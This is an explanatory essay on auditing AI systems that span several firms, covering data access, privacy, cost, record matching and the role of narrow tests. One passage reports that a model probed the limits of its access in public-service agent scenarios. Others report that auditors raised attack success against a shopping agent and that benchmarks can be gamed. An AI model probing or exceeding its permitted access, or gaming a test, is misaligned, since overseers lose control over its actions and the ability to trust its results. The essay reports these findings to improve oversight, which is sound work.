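Auditors often lack access to the other companies in a process. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams can usually see everything, outside auditors see part of a system, and independent researchers see only its inputs and outputs. Firm A has no right to read Firm B's logs unless a contract grants one. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies demand enough data for an independent audit before they buy a system, when they still have bargaining power. Firm A could similarly ask Firm B for a test account and see whether Firm B's sales agent questions an order for 600 pallets. If Firm B refuses, the auditor can still examine Firm A's side and state what remains unknown.

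Firm B may have good reason to refuse, since its logs could reveal other customers' prices. A third party could read both firms' logs and report only the findings, though both firms would have to trust it. Secure records also create a privacy problem because they preserve personal data for longer. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest securing only the records that the audit's conclusions depend on.

Protecting privacy can also remove information that an audit needs. Jobindex stopped asking new candidates for their gender in 2021 so that gender couldn't influence recruiters. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names to check for bias. In Barcelona, 24% of the records didn't list a gender. An organisation could store such information where auditors can read it but the people making decisions can't.

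Cost is a serious obstacle to testing people and AI together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the main expenses: recruiting experts, designing a standard way for them to work with the AI, and running matching tests of the AI alone. But the Barcelona and Jobindex studies used existing records, and Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment during normal operations.

Skipping a team test can also lead to more human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. On 1,000 orders, the difference would be 96 reviews, or nearly five hours at three minutes each.

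AI can make auditing cheaper, but auditors and their AI tools then form another team that needs testing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in a shopping agent with AI assistance. The average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. An audit firm that uses such tools could test its staff with planted errors, as Reid and colleagues suggest for approvers.

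### Records that don't match and findings nobody can use

Even an auditor with full access may be unable to match the firms' records. Vadlamani and colleagues describe data pipelines and records of where data came from as fragmented. For example, Firm A might log an order in pallets when sending it, while Firm B logs it in lorry loads when accepting it. If Firm B gives every incoming message a new number, an auditor could mistake the late duplicate for a third genuine order.

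The two firms could keep different systems and agree on a shared order number and a few fields, such as the quantity, the time and the agent responsible. Before the audit begins, the auditor could trace ten orders through both sets of records. If the auditor can't match three of them, the firms know what to fix before paying for a full analysis.

A wide audit may also produce findings that nobody feels responsible for. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the differences in shortlisting came from the candidates who registered, the platform's filtering or the analysts' choices, so each party can plausibly blame the others.

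The agency could narrow this down with small experiments, such as asking two analysts to fill the same vacancy, or giving one analyst's keywords to another and comparing the shortlists. If the same keywords led to different shortlists, the agency would have reason to standardise the final review. At Firm A, a finding that "approval is weak" would be too vague to act on without a specific change and a person to make it, such as "the operations manager should cap large orders at 20 an hour".

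The people who receive the findings also need to be able to check them. Park and colleagues interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know what an audit had covered, whether they could reproduce a failure after trying to fix it, and how well the auditing agents worked. Four people can't represent the profession, but these are reasonable minimum requirements for any audit report.

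### Why narrow tests are still useful

Narrow tests avoid many of these problems. A tester can give ten models identical inputs, compare the results, and repeat the test after every update without another company's help. Vadlamani and colleagues credit such benchmarks with enabling rapid progress in machine learning, but they also warn that companies can game benchmarks, as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests.

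*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models as public-service agents. When it ranked them by how much work they produced, a test without any realistic context gave much the same order as a test with public-service records. But the test without context could not show whether a model read the records before acting. A good safety score can also be misleading. Mistral-Small-2603 probed the limits of its access less often than any other model in the public-service scenarios, but it also wrote few files.

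Narrow tests alone can give false reassurance. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but not of the hiring process around them. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had published an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring in the city.

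Narrow tests are most valuable when they supply evidence that a wide audit lacks. If Galdón-Clavell had been able to send TalentClue pairs of profiles that differed only in sex, the results would have shown whether the platform contributed to the gap. A wide audit can also show which narrow tests are worth running. After the overflow, Firm A could run two short tests whenever it changes a model or the stock record. One would give a single agent the real record and check that it orders no more than 400 pallets. The other would run both agents together and check their combined total.
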